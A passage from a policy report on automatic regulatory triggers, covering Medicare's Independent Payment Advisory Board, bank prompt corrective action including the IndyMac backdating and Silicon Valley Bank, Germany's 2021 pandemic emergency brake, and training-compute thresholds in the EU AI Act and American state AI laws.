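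Congress also tried to limit its own power to interfere. Members could change the proposal only if their version saved at least as much, and the Senate needed a three-fifths vote to waive this rule. To end the process, both chambers had to pass a resolution with prescribed wording by a three-fifths majority. Members had to introduce it by February 1, 2017, and Congress had to enact it by August 15 of that year.

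These restrictions were weaker than they looked because either chamber could change its rules at any time, as the act acknowledged. The House suspended the special procedures in 2013, 2015 and 2017. *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (Hahn, Davis and Liu, 2017) explains that they remained in force only in the Senate.

### Objections to the board and its repeal

Opponents objected to letting an unelected board make decisions about Medicare. The Mercatus Center's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* argues that the board could have rewritten payment rules that Congress had traditionally set. Scott Gottlieb, a physician who later led the Food and Drug Administration, argued in 2012 that setting prices affects patients' access to care and so needs close public scrutiny.

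The board's defenders thought its main advantage was keeping legislators out. Brookings' *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) compares it to the Federal Reserve, which Congress created because it knew politicians would be tempted to misuse monetary policy. CBPP's *Independent Payment Advisory Board Will Help Reduce Health Costs* describes the board as a backstop in case other savings fell short, and denies that it would usurp Congress's role. That is true in that Congress could have passed its own savings instead, but it would have had to do so within seven months. If it failed, the cuts would have taken effect without court review.

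The act prohibited the board from rationing care, restricting benefits or raising patients' costs, but some critics still called it a "death panel". The more serious concern was that doctors might turn away Medicare patients if Medicare's fees fell too far. The act protected hospitals and some other providers from the board's cuts until the end of 2019, so doctors, drug plans and private insurers would have borne more of them. However, CBO estimated before the act passed that the board would save only $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, or about 0.4% of Medicare spending.

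A physician sued, claiming that Congress had given the board legislative power without adequate guidance. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014 without ruling on his claim, because the board might never cut his fees. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The actuary never found that spending growth exceeded the target. In 2016 he expected this to happen the next year, but in 2017 he forecast much lower growth in spending per patient. His forecast for 2018, for example, fell from 4.32% to 1.51%. This moved the first year in which the board would have to act to 2021. Hahn and colleagues give this as the reason no President nominated any members. Cost and Herzberg, in *Failure to Launch*, instead blame the board's design, and point out that Republicans in Congress had cut its funding and that members of both parties wanted to abolish it.

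Supporters of the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) still thought it would be needed. McDonough, in The Milbank Quarterly, saw it as a way to control drug prices when Congress could not. The Health Care Blog's *The Critics Are Wrong About IPAB* argues that Medicare needed the board if it was to keep moving away from paying doctors and hospitals separately for each service.

CBO estimated in October 2017 that repeal would cost $17.5 billion between 2022 and 2027, even though the trigger had never fired. CBO called the board "a one-sided bet" because it could reduce spending but never increase it. For example, if the board had a one in four chance of saving $8 billion in a given year, repeal would have an expected cost of $2 billion that year.

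Members of Congress introduced three resolutions with the prescribed wording in early 2017, but Congress enacted none of them by the August deadline. It repealed the board through an ordinary budget law on February 9, 2018, with 71 votes in the Senate. Ian Spatz, writing in Health Affairs, attributed the repeal to a belief in both parties that Congress should not delegate its power over Medicare's rules, and to the strong political forces that encouraged that belief.

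## Bank capital thresholds that oblige regulators to act

Bank regulators have less freedom to set a trigger aside than Congress had with Medicare. In the 1980s, federal regulators let many savings and loans stay open after losses had wiped out the owners' money, and the cost to the government grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a procedure that obliges regulators to tighten restrictions on a bank as it weakens, and normally to close it before the owners' money is gone.

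Without such a duty, almost everyone involved has a reason to wait. Insured depositors can leave their money in a failing bank because the federal Deposit Insurance Fund will repay them, generally up to $250,000 each. The owners have little left to lose, so they may gamble on risky loans. Closing the bank would bring immediate protests, so a regulator may prefer to wait and hope the bank recovers.

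### Measuring a bank's capital

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, made up of $10 million in cash, $40 million in mortgages and $50 million in business loans. It owes depositors $93 million. The remaining $7 million is its capital, which belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. The bank's leverage ratio, which is its capital divided by its total assets, is 7%.

Regulators also use a risk-based ratio, in which safer assets count for less. If cash counts for nothing, mortgages for half their value and business loans for their full value, the bank has $70 million of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 10%. If it writes off $2 million of business loans, its capital falls to $5 million and its risk-based ratio to 7.4%. This loss, equal to 2% of its assets, moves the bank from the top category in this table to the third.

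| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | and 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | and 4% or more | The bank needs a waiver to accept brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | or below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
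| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | or below 3% | The regulator must take at least one further measure |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify an alternative |

Tangible equity is roughly the owners' capital minus intangible assets such as goodwill. Regulators also apply ratios based on narrower definitions of capital, and a bank's weakest ratio determines its category.

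### What the regulator must do

The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, generally gives an undercapitalized bank 45 days to submit a plan and the regulator 60 days to decide on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally cannot expand, open branches or buy other companies.

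If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized or fails to produce an acceptable plan, the regulator must choose from a list of stronger measures, including dismissing managers. The regulator must make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless the regulator determines that a particular measure would not serve the law's purpose. The bank cannot give senior executives bonuses or raises without the regulator's written approval.

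When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2%, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and sells or liquidates it, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. It must renew that decision every 90 days. After about nine months, it must appoint a receiver if the bank is still below the threshold, unless the bank meets several tests of recovery and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

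If a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, Congress also requires the agency's inspector general to report on how the agency supervised the bank and applied these rules.

Regulators have mostly done what the law requires. In a 2007 review, GAO found that they had generally identified banks short of capital, demanded plans to restore it, and taken steps to close, sell or merge the weakest banks. This was a mild test because the economy had been strong for most of the period reviewed.

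### IndyMac and the backdated $18 million

A bank calculates its own capital and reports it every quarter. Examiners can challenge the figures, but when a borrower stops paying, capital falls only when the bank recognises the loss by setting money aside for it or writing off the loan. Managers of a weak bank have a reason to delay this, much as an AI developer evaluating its own model has a reason to find it safe.

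IndyMac, a California savings institution, grew from about $5 billion of assets in 2000 to over $30 billion in early 2008. It made mortgages, often without checking borrowers' incomes, and sold them to investors. According to the Treasury Department inspector general's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009), senior managers saw as early as 2004 that property values might fall. Yet the bank's reserves for bad loans shrank as a share of its lending until 2007. Investors then stopped buying its mortgages, which left it with $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell.

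IndyMac came to rely on brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers and place with banks that offer good rates. Its brokered deposits grew from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008. To keep accepting them without a waiver, IndyMac had to remain well capitalized. But its auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections that would have put its risk-based capital ratio for March 31 below the required 10%.

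On May 9, IndyMac's chief executive asked a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the bank's regulator, whether the bank could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by March 31. The director agreed, according to Treasury OIG's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009). The parent company paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay above the threshold.

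OTS closed IndyMac two months later, and the FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $10.7 billion. IndyMac had made the bad loans over several years, and OTS had taken no enforcement action against it until June 2008, so the backdating cannot explain a loss of that size. But the abrupt cutoff had given IndyMac a reason to backdate $18 million in capital, and the official responsible for enforcing the cutoff had helped.

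The inspector general examined five other savings institutions that had backdated capital. In one case, a senior OTS official in Washington had told staff to arrange the backdating. In another, OTS objected but did not make the bank correct its report. That bank's finance chief had warned examiners that losing well-capitalized status could cause a liquidity crisis, because the bank needed brokered deposits. OTS ordered only one of the six institutions to reverse the entry.

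### How the rule performed from 2006 to 2010

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined all 569 insured banks that became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed during the period, 46 merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end. Only 30 were open, no longer undercapitalized and not on the problem list. The thresholds therefore produced few obvious false alarms, although some of the 30 may have recovered because of the restrictions the thresholds triggered.

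The thresholds triggered too late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters before failing. Two-fifths had skipped the undercapitalized category and entered the process at one of the two lower levels. A further 25 banks failed without falling below the thresholds.

All 270 failures that went through the process cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. If reported capital had been accurate, closing a bank with 2% capital left would have cost the fund little. The losses imply that many banks' assets were worth far less than their reports showed, at least when the FDIC had to sell them.

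For the 25 banks that failed without crossing a threshold, the median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison includes only failed banks, so it misses any that survived because the rule had made them raise capital in time. The 25 banks also tended to be larger, and may have had fewer liquid assets and less reliable funding.

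The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the review covered an exceptionally bad period, when troubled banks could hardly raise capital. GAO replied that such periods are the real test of the rule.

### Evidence that the rule helped

The number of undercapitalized banks and savings institutions fell from 1,235 in 1992, when the rule took effect, to 14 in 2005. GAO attributed this partly to the strong economy, so the rule's contribution is unclear. FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, so much of the rule's effect may be on banks that never trigger it.

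Regulators also told GAO that the 90-day deadline helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to keep them open. It also gave the FDIC time to find buyers, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the regulators themselves. One industry group complained that the rule deepens downturns because banks have to preserve their capital when they most need to use it.

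### Silicon Valley Bank

Three of the four regulators told GAO in 2011 that banks with sudden liquidity problems had often failed before their capital fell to a threshold. Silicon Valley Bank failed this way in March 2023. It had taken large deposits from technology companies, most of them above the insured limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let a bank keep bonds on its books at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so about $15 billion of losses did not reduce Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital. Its risk-based ratio was about 16% at the end of 2022.

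On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC first estimated the loss from the failure at about $20 billion.

This was a missed alarm, because the bank's last quarterly report still showed it as well capitalized. If it had valued all its bonds at market prices, its equity would have fallen from about $16 billion to about $1 billion, or 0.5% of its assets, far below the 2% threshold. Even then, a regulator using the full 90 days would have needed depositors to leave their money in the bank in the meantime.

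### Earlier indicators and false alarms

Capital is usually one of the last things to deteriorate at a failing bank. In early 2007, bad loans made up 1.3% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6% at healthy ones. A year later, the figures were 4.5% and 1.3%. GAO combined bad loans with earnings, liquid assets, unstable funding and capital in a statistical model. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that went on to fail without crossing a capital threshold, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

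Regulators had also seen many of the problems. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and late 2010, more than four-fifths had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days. But in a sample of 60 that failed by June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. Regulators had the information and the power to act but often waited, so GAO recommended that they consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier.

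Congress's 1991 act called for numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, but in 1994 Congress gave regulators wide discretion over them, and regulators rarely used that power. Regulators also tried in the 1990s to make capital requirements reflect heavy lending to a single sector, but could not find a reliable measure.

The main objection is that an earlier trigger would catch many sound banks. Suppose 300 of 8,000 banks will fail within a year, and a new indicator identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 240 failing banks and 385 sound ones. Each false alarm takes examiners' time, may force a sound bank to cut lending, and could start a run if the news gets out. The FDIC told GAO that triggers based on anything but capital seemed more likely to have unintended consequences. GAO answered that the basis for this concern was unclear.

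Measuring capital at market values would have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's losses, and the Federal Reserve told GAO in 2011 that changes to the accounting rules showed promise. However, many other banks with large unrealized losses in 2023 survived, partly because their depositors stayed and accepted low interest. Some economists would instead watch the prices of a bank's shares or debt. The bank does not calculate these prices itself, but they also fall in a general panic.

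Regulators began considering non-capital triggers in January 2013 but had added none by June 2015, when GAO last reported on them. They raised some of the capital ratios in 2013. The 1991 procedure is still in force, and Counsel Stack's *Prompt corrective action* lists its text as current for the 2025–2026 Congress.

Recent changes have mostly loosened the rules around these thresholds. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed narrowing the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" to focus on material financial harm, which would give examiners less room to act on poor management before it led to losses. In November 2025 regulators eased a leverage requirement for banks owned by the largest American financial groups. These banks had needed a ratio of 6% to count as well capitalized, and the new rule replaced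 this with a requirement capped at 4%. Regulators argued that the old ratio had discouraged banks from holding and trading safe government bonds.

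## Germany's 2021 law tying pandemic restrictions to the infection rate

In April 2021, during the third wave of COVID-19, the German parliament passed a law that automatically imposed a curfew, limits on meetings and other restrictions on any district where the infection rate passed a threshold. The law, section 28b of the Infection Protection Act, became known as the *Bundesnotbremse*, or federal emergency brake. Infections can double in two weeks, so even a short delay in responding lets them grow considerably.

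### The thresholds and the restrictions

The indicator was the number of new infections per 100,000 inhabitants that a district had reported over the past seven days. The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), the federal public health agency, published each district's rate every day. A district of 200,000 people with 220 new cases in a week had a rate of 110.

If the infection rate exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, the restrictions began two days later. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) describes them. People could not leave their homes between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., except for reasons such as work, emergencies and care. They could also go out to exercise alone until midnight. A household could meet only one person from outside it, plus that person's children under 14. The law also restricted shops, restaurants, sport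 and culture.

Some measures had higher thresholds. The figure for shops is from the state health ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia (MAGS NRW, 2021), and the figures for schools are from the court's companion decision, *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021).

| Seven-day rate | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | Curfew and contact limits begin, and pupils alternate between school and home |
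| Above 150 | Shops face further restrictions |
| Above 165 | Classroom lessons stop and day-care centres close |

States could exempt final-year classes and special needs schools from the closures. The curfew and contact limits ended on the second day after the rate had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. The whole section expired on June 30, 2021.

State authorities had to announce the dates, but they did not decide whether to impose the restrictions. According to a paper from Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the measures applied directly by force of law, and the whole of Berlin counted as one district.

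### Why parliament replaced the states' agreement

In early March 2021 the federal chancellor and the leaders of the 16 states had agreed on a similar rule. If a region's rate exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, the stricter restrictions that had applied until March 7 would return. But each state had to write the rule into its own regulations, and the states interpreted and applied it differently. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of people allowed to meet varied between states even at rates of 100 or more. The federal health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) wrote in its draft of the law that earlier measures, which began at a rate of 50, had not stopped the rate from doubling to 100.

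By the time parliament acted, much of the country was already past the threshold. The Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg (2021), the government of a large southern state, reported a rate of 170.5 on April 17. When the restrictions first took effect on April 24, Hagen and eight other districts in North Rhine-Westphalia were already subject to the school closure rule, according to the state's official gazette, Ministerialblatt NRW (2021). In these places the law imposed a lockdown immediately. It set in advance only when the lockdown would end and what would happen in districts that crossed the threshold later.

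### From infection to curfew

The government of Baden-Württemberg estimated that every 100 infected people were infecting 124 others. If each round of infections takes four days, cases double about every 13 days.

Suppose people develop symptoms five days after infection and take a test two days later. The laboratory reports the result the next day, and the RKI publishes it the day after. The published rate then lags infections by nine days. The table shows a district where cases double every 13 days. The actual rate counts only the past week's infections that will eventually appear in the statistics.

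| Day | Event | Actual rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actual rate passes 100 | 100 | 62 |
| 5 | People infected on day 0 develop symptoms | 131 | 81 |
| 7 | They take a test | 145 | 90 |
| 9 | The published rate passes 100 | 162 | 100 |
| 11 | The published rate is above 100 for the third day | 180 | 111 |
| 13 | The restrictions take effect | 200 | 124 |

The actual rate has doubled by the time the curfew begins. Even if the restrictions then prevented every new infection, the published rate would keep rising for nine more days, from 124 to 200. Residents and politicians might conclude that the curfew had failed.

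The result depends heavily on how fast cases grow. If they doubled every seven days, the actual rate would reach about 360 before the restrictions began. If they doubled every three days, it would pass 2,000, meaning 2% of the district's population would be catching the virus each week. The same arithmetic applies to any indicator that grows exponentially, including some measures of AI capability.

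Only four of the 13 days come from the law itself. If restrictions had begun on the first day the published rate was above 100, the actual rate would have been 162 instead of 200. But a district could then have gone into lockdown because a laboratory sent in several days of results at once. Parliament could instead have lowered the threshold, but a fixed threshold can be right for only one speed of growth. For restrictions to begin at an actual rate of 100, the published threshold would have to be 50 if cases double every 13 days, and about 28 if they double every seven.

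The restrictions also ended with a delay. If the published rate fell below 100 on a Monday and stayed there, the fifth working day was Friday and the curfew ended on Sunday. With the example's nine-day reporting delay, the actual rate would have fallen below 100 fifteen days before the curfew ended.

### Disputes over the indicator

Critics questioned whether the infection rate was the right measure. The Federal Constitutional Court put this question to medical and scientific bodies, asking whether a rate of 100 showed that hospitals were in danger or that health offices could no longer trace contacts.

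One difficulty was that the rate depended on how many people took tests. If a district has 200 infections a week per 100,000 people and detects half of them, its rate is 100. If it tests more widely and detects 60%, its rate rises to 120 and the restrictions begin, although infections haven't increased. The law required pupils and teachers to take two tests a week to attend school, which could raise the rate. A district could also lower its rate by testing fewer people.

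Holidays also distorted the figures. Schuppert and colleagues found such large gaps in reporting around Easter 2021 that they used only the average change from the beginning to the end of the holidays.

When parliament passed the law, only 6.9% of the population had received two doses of a vaccine, but these were mostly old people, who were the most likely to die of the disease. As more people were vaccinated, the same infection rate would put fewer patients in hospital. Parliament dealt with part of this problem by letting the federal government make exemptions by regulation. On May 8 the government used this power to relax the rules for people who had been vaccinated or had recovered, but the threshold stayed at 100.

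The number of patients in intensive care would have been a more direct measure of the strain on hospitals, and harder to change by testing more or fewer people. On April 22, 5,049 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. But people usually enter intensive care well after they test positive. If that adds a week to the delay in the example, the actual rate reaches 290 before the restrictions begin.

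Parliament chose the infection rate because it gave the earliest warning and because the public could easily look it up and understand it. The court accepted both reasons. It also accepted that health offices in many areas could no longer trace contacts once the rate exceeded 100.

### Evidence on whether the law worked

Schuppert and colleagues compared the average daily growth in cases over three periods, in every state and for several age groups. Cases grew quickly from March 17 to 29 and more slowly until April 24. After the law took effect, they fell until May 14. The growth rate dropped much more after the law than before it, except in Hamburg, which had introduced a curfew and strict contact limits three weeks earlier and showed no significant change when the federal law began. Before the law, cases grew more slowly in states with strict contact limits than in states with looser ones,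 but this difference disappeared after the law took effect.

These patterns would be expected if the restrictions worked, but they do not show how much of the fall the law caused. The law took effect across the whole country on the same day, so there was no similar group of districts without it. Districts that stayed below 100 are a poor comparison because they had fewer infections to begin with. The slowdown had started about three weeks before the law, during the school holidays, when people were also changing their behaviour, and it might have continued anyway. The researchers ruled out warmer weather as a cause, since both April and May were unusually cold, and found a clear fall among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated.

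The reporting delay is another problem. If cases take nine days to appear in the statistics, most of those reported between April 24 and May 2 came from infections before the restrictions began. Those dates cover almost half of the period in which the study measured the law's effect.

A trigger can also look more effective than it is because it takes effect when the indicator is unusually high. Some districts cross the threshold because of a single outbreak, for example in a factory, and their rates would soon fall even without restrictions.

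*Measuring the effects of COVID-19-related night curfews* (2022), a study of the second wave, had a better comparison group. It compared counties in the state of Hesse that had the same restrictions, except that state rules required some of them to add a night curfew. It found no statistically significant effect of the curfews on the growth of infections. This does not rule out a small benefit, and the study measured only the effect of adding a curfew to existing restrictions.

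The RKI's *StopptCOVID-Studie* related many kinds of restriction across Germany to the number of people each infected person went on to infect. Researchers have to estimate that number from reported cases, so changes in testing and gaps in reporting over holidays can distort the result.

### How the court judged a restriction without an official's decision

By mid-August 2021 people had brought more than 300 lawsuits and constitutional complaints against the law, according to IamExpat. In May the court had refused to suspend the curfew while it considered the case, but stressed in *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021) that its refusal did not mean the curfew was constitutional. On November 19 it unanimously upheld the curfew and the contact limits, and in a separate decision it upheld the school closures.

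The German complainants objected that parliament had left the executive too little power, whereas the losing side in the American cases on contingent legislation had argued that Congress gave it too much. Normally an authority orders a restriction, and the person affected can challenge that order in court. The 2021 law restricted everyone in a district directly, so there was no order to challenge.

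The Federal Constitutional Court answered that the executive still had most of its usual work, since officials interpreted the rules and exemptions, monitored compliance and imposed fines. Parliament also had a good reason to act directly, because the states had applied their earlier agreement unevenly. The judges would have been stricter about a law aimed at particular people, but this one applied to almost everyone in Germany.

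The complainants still had some access to the ordinary courts. Anyone who thought the curfew did not apply to them could ask an administrative court to declare this. The realistic alternative to the statute was a general regulation by a state government, which would have taken no more account of individual cases than the statute did.

The curfew raised a further difficulty because the German constitution allows restrictions on a person's freedom of movement only "pursuant to a law". The complainants could argue that this phrase requires an official to decide each case under the law. The court conceded that the constitution's safeguards were designed mainly for situations such as arrest, where the state physically controls a person. But it held that a statute could also impose a restriction directly, since a statute cannot physically seize anyone.

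The court did find that the automatic design made the interference with people's freedom more serious, because nobody could avoid the restrictions by taking their own precautions. It accepted the interference because of the danger to life in April 2021, but warned that extensive curfews are an option only in situations of extreme danger.

The court asked whether parliament's predictions had been reasonable when it passed the law, not whether they later proved correct. The experts the court consulted could not separate the effect of the curfew from that of the other measures, but the court held that this did not make the law unconstitutional, because parliament had acted under uncertainty to protect lives.

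### School closures and the expiry date

The strongest argument against the law concerned schools. Between December 2020 and February 2021, before the law existed, schools were in effect closed for 61 school days. The president of the German Teachers' Association estimated in May 2021 that each pupil had lost 350 to 800 hours of classroom lessons since the pandemic began. Primary school children and those from poorer families had fallen furthest behind.

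The complainants argued that schools could safely stay open if pupils took two tests a week. Statisticians at the University of Munich told the court that this would curb infections better than closing schools, because it would find cases that otherwise went unnoticed. None of the other experts agreed that testing was clearly better, and the court left the choice to parliament. It noted that parliament had already given schools special treatment by setting their closure threshold at 165 instead of 100. According to Lex-Atlas, a legal commentary, the court also recognised for the first time that children have a constitutional right to school education. Some families then took their complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, which notified the German government of the case.

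The law was upheld by the Federal Constitutional Court partly because it had an expiry date. The court said that the longer a severe restriction lasts, the better the evidence for it has to be, and that parliament cannot keep relying on assumptions it could have tested. Several experts said that nobody had collected the data needed to design less harmful measures for schools, although the pandemic had lasted more than a year. The court excused this partly because the law was in force for only about two months.

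The restrictions did not apply anywhere after June 11, and the law expired as scheduled on June 30. Parliament did not have to repeal it, but would have had to pass a new law to use the same trigger in a later wave.

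## AI thresholds already in force, in statutes and in developers' commitments

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as an indicator. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate it before the model exists, whereas the German law acted on infections that had happened about nine days earlier.

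American state laws also use training compute to decide which developers must report on their models and plan for the risks. These laws do not set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add a particular safeguard. AI developers have set such thresholds in their own policies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the highest level in its policy.

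### The European threshold of 10^25

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then classes the model as having systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

According to the Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), the compute needed to train many language models is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so under the guidelines it should make the estimate before the main training run and notify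 the Commission within two weeks if the result exceeds the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Developers who release their models under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties, unless the model is above the threshold.

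These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

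*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's voluntary code of practice on safety had called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but did not delay these duties for general-purpose models.

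### Contesting the presumption and changing the number

When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not belong in the class. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

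The standard for this argument is relative. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and according to the guidelines, that level is expected to rise. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train would have been among the most advanced in 2023 but is unlikely to be now, so its developer should have a good case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This allows the EU to cover models that a purely numerical rule would miss, provided somebody notices them.

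The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no deadline, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the article also has no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming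 test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the consolidated law of July 27, 2026 still has the original figure.

The EU did not need a new vote, but it still took more than a year to decide. This may be partly because companies find it hard to plan around a threshold that changes often.

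### The American thresholds of 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It also covered companies that rented out very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could do without Congress because Congress had never voted on the threshold.

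California then passed SB 53 in September 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds a second test based on the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also combine a 10^26 threshold with a revenue test.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
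| California SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| California SB 53 | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report to the state on risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP, with further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model; larger developers must also publish safety protocols |
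| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Report to the federal government |

None of these thresholds by itself stops a developer from training or releasing a model. The consequences are mostly paperwork, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

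The revenue test spares small companies, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims. It also leaves a gap, because revenue is a poor guide to danger. If a new company with no customers raised $3 billion from investors and spent it on a training run above 10^26 FLOP, it would have to publish the basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that it might then need to pass another law.

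The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. JD Supra reports that it also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million. In the final negotiations, New York adopted California's definition of a covered model, which does not mention these smaller models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models.

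California's rule for updating its definitions is weaker than Europe's. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. The legislature can ignore the recommendation, as Congress could with the Medicare funding warning.

### What training compute measures, and what it misses

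Compute is a convenient indicator because a developer knows it early and can calculate it instead of spending months on testing. It also has some relation to ability. To test this, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to separate a huge model from a tiny one, but not to tell whether a model near 10^25 is above or below it.

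Developers report the figure themselves, much as banks calculate their own capital. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figure or detect undeclared training runs. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), discusses possible checks, including comparing two methods of estimation, monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

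The EU guidelines also allow an error of 30%, since estimates made before training cannot be exact. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 could therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. This will not matter for most models, but it weakens the rule for those near the threshold, where a developer has a reason to understate the number.

Distillation is a larger problem. A developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one that performs some tasks almost as well. If the large model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the small one takes 5 × 10^24, only the large one passes the threshold, because the EU guidelines do not count the large model's training towards the small one. They do count the computation spent on generating private training data, including data that the developer discards, which partly addresses the problem.

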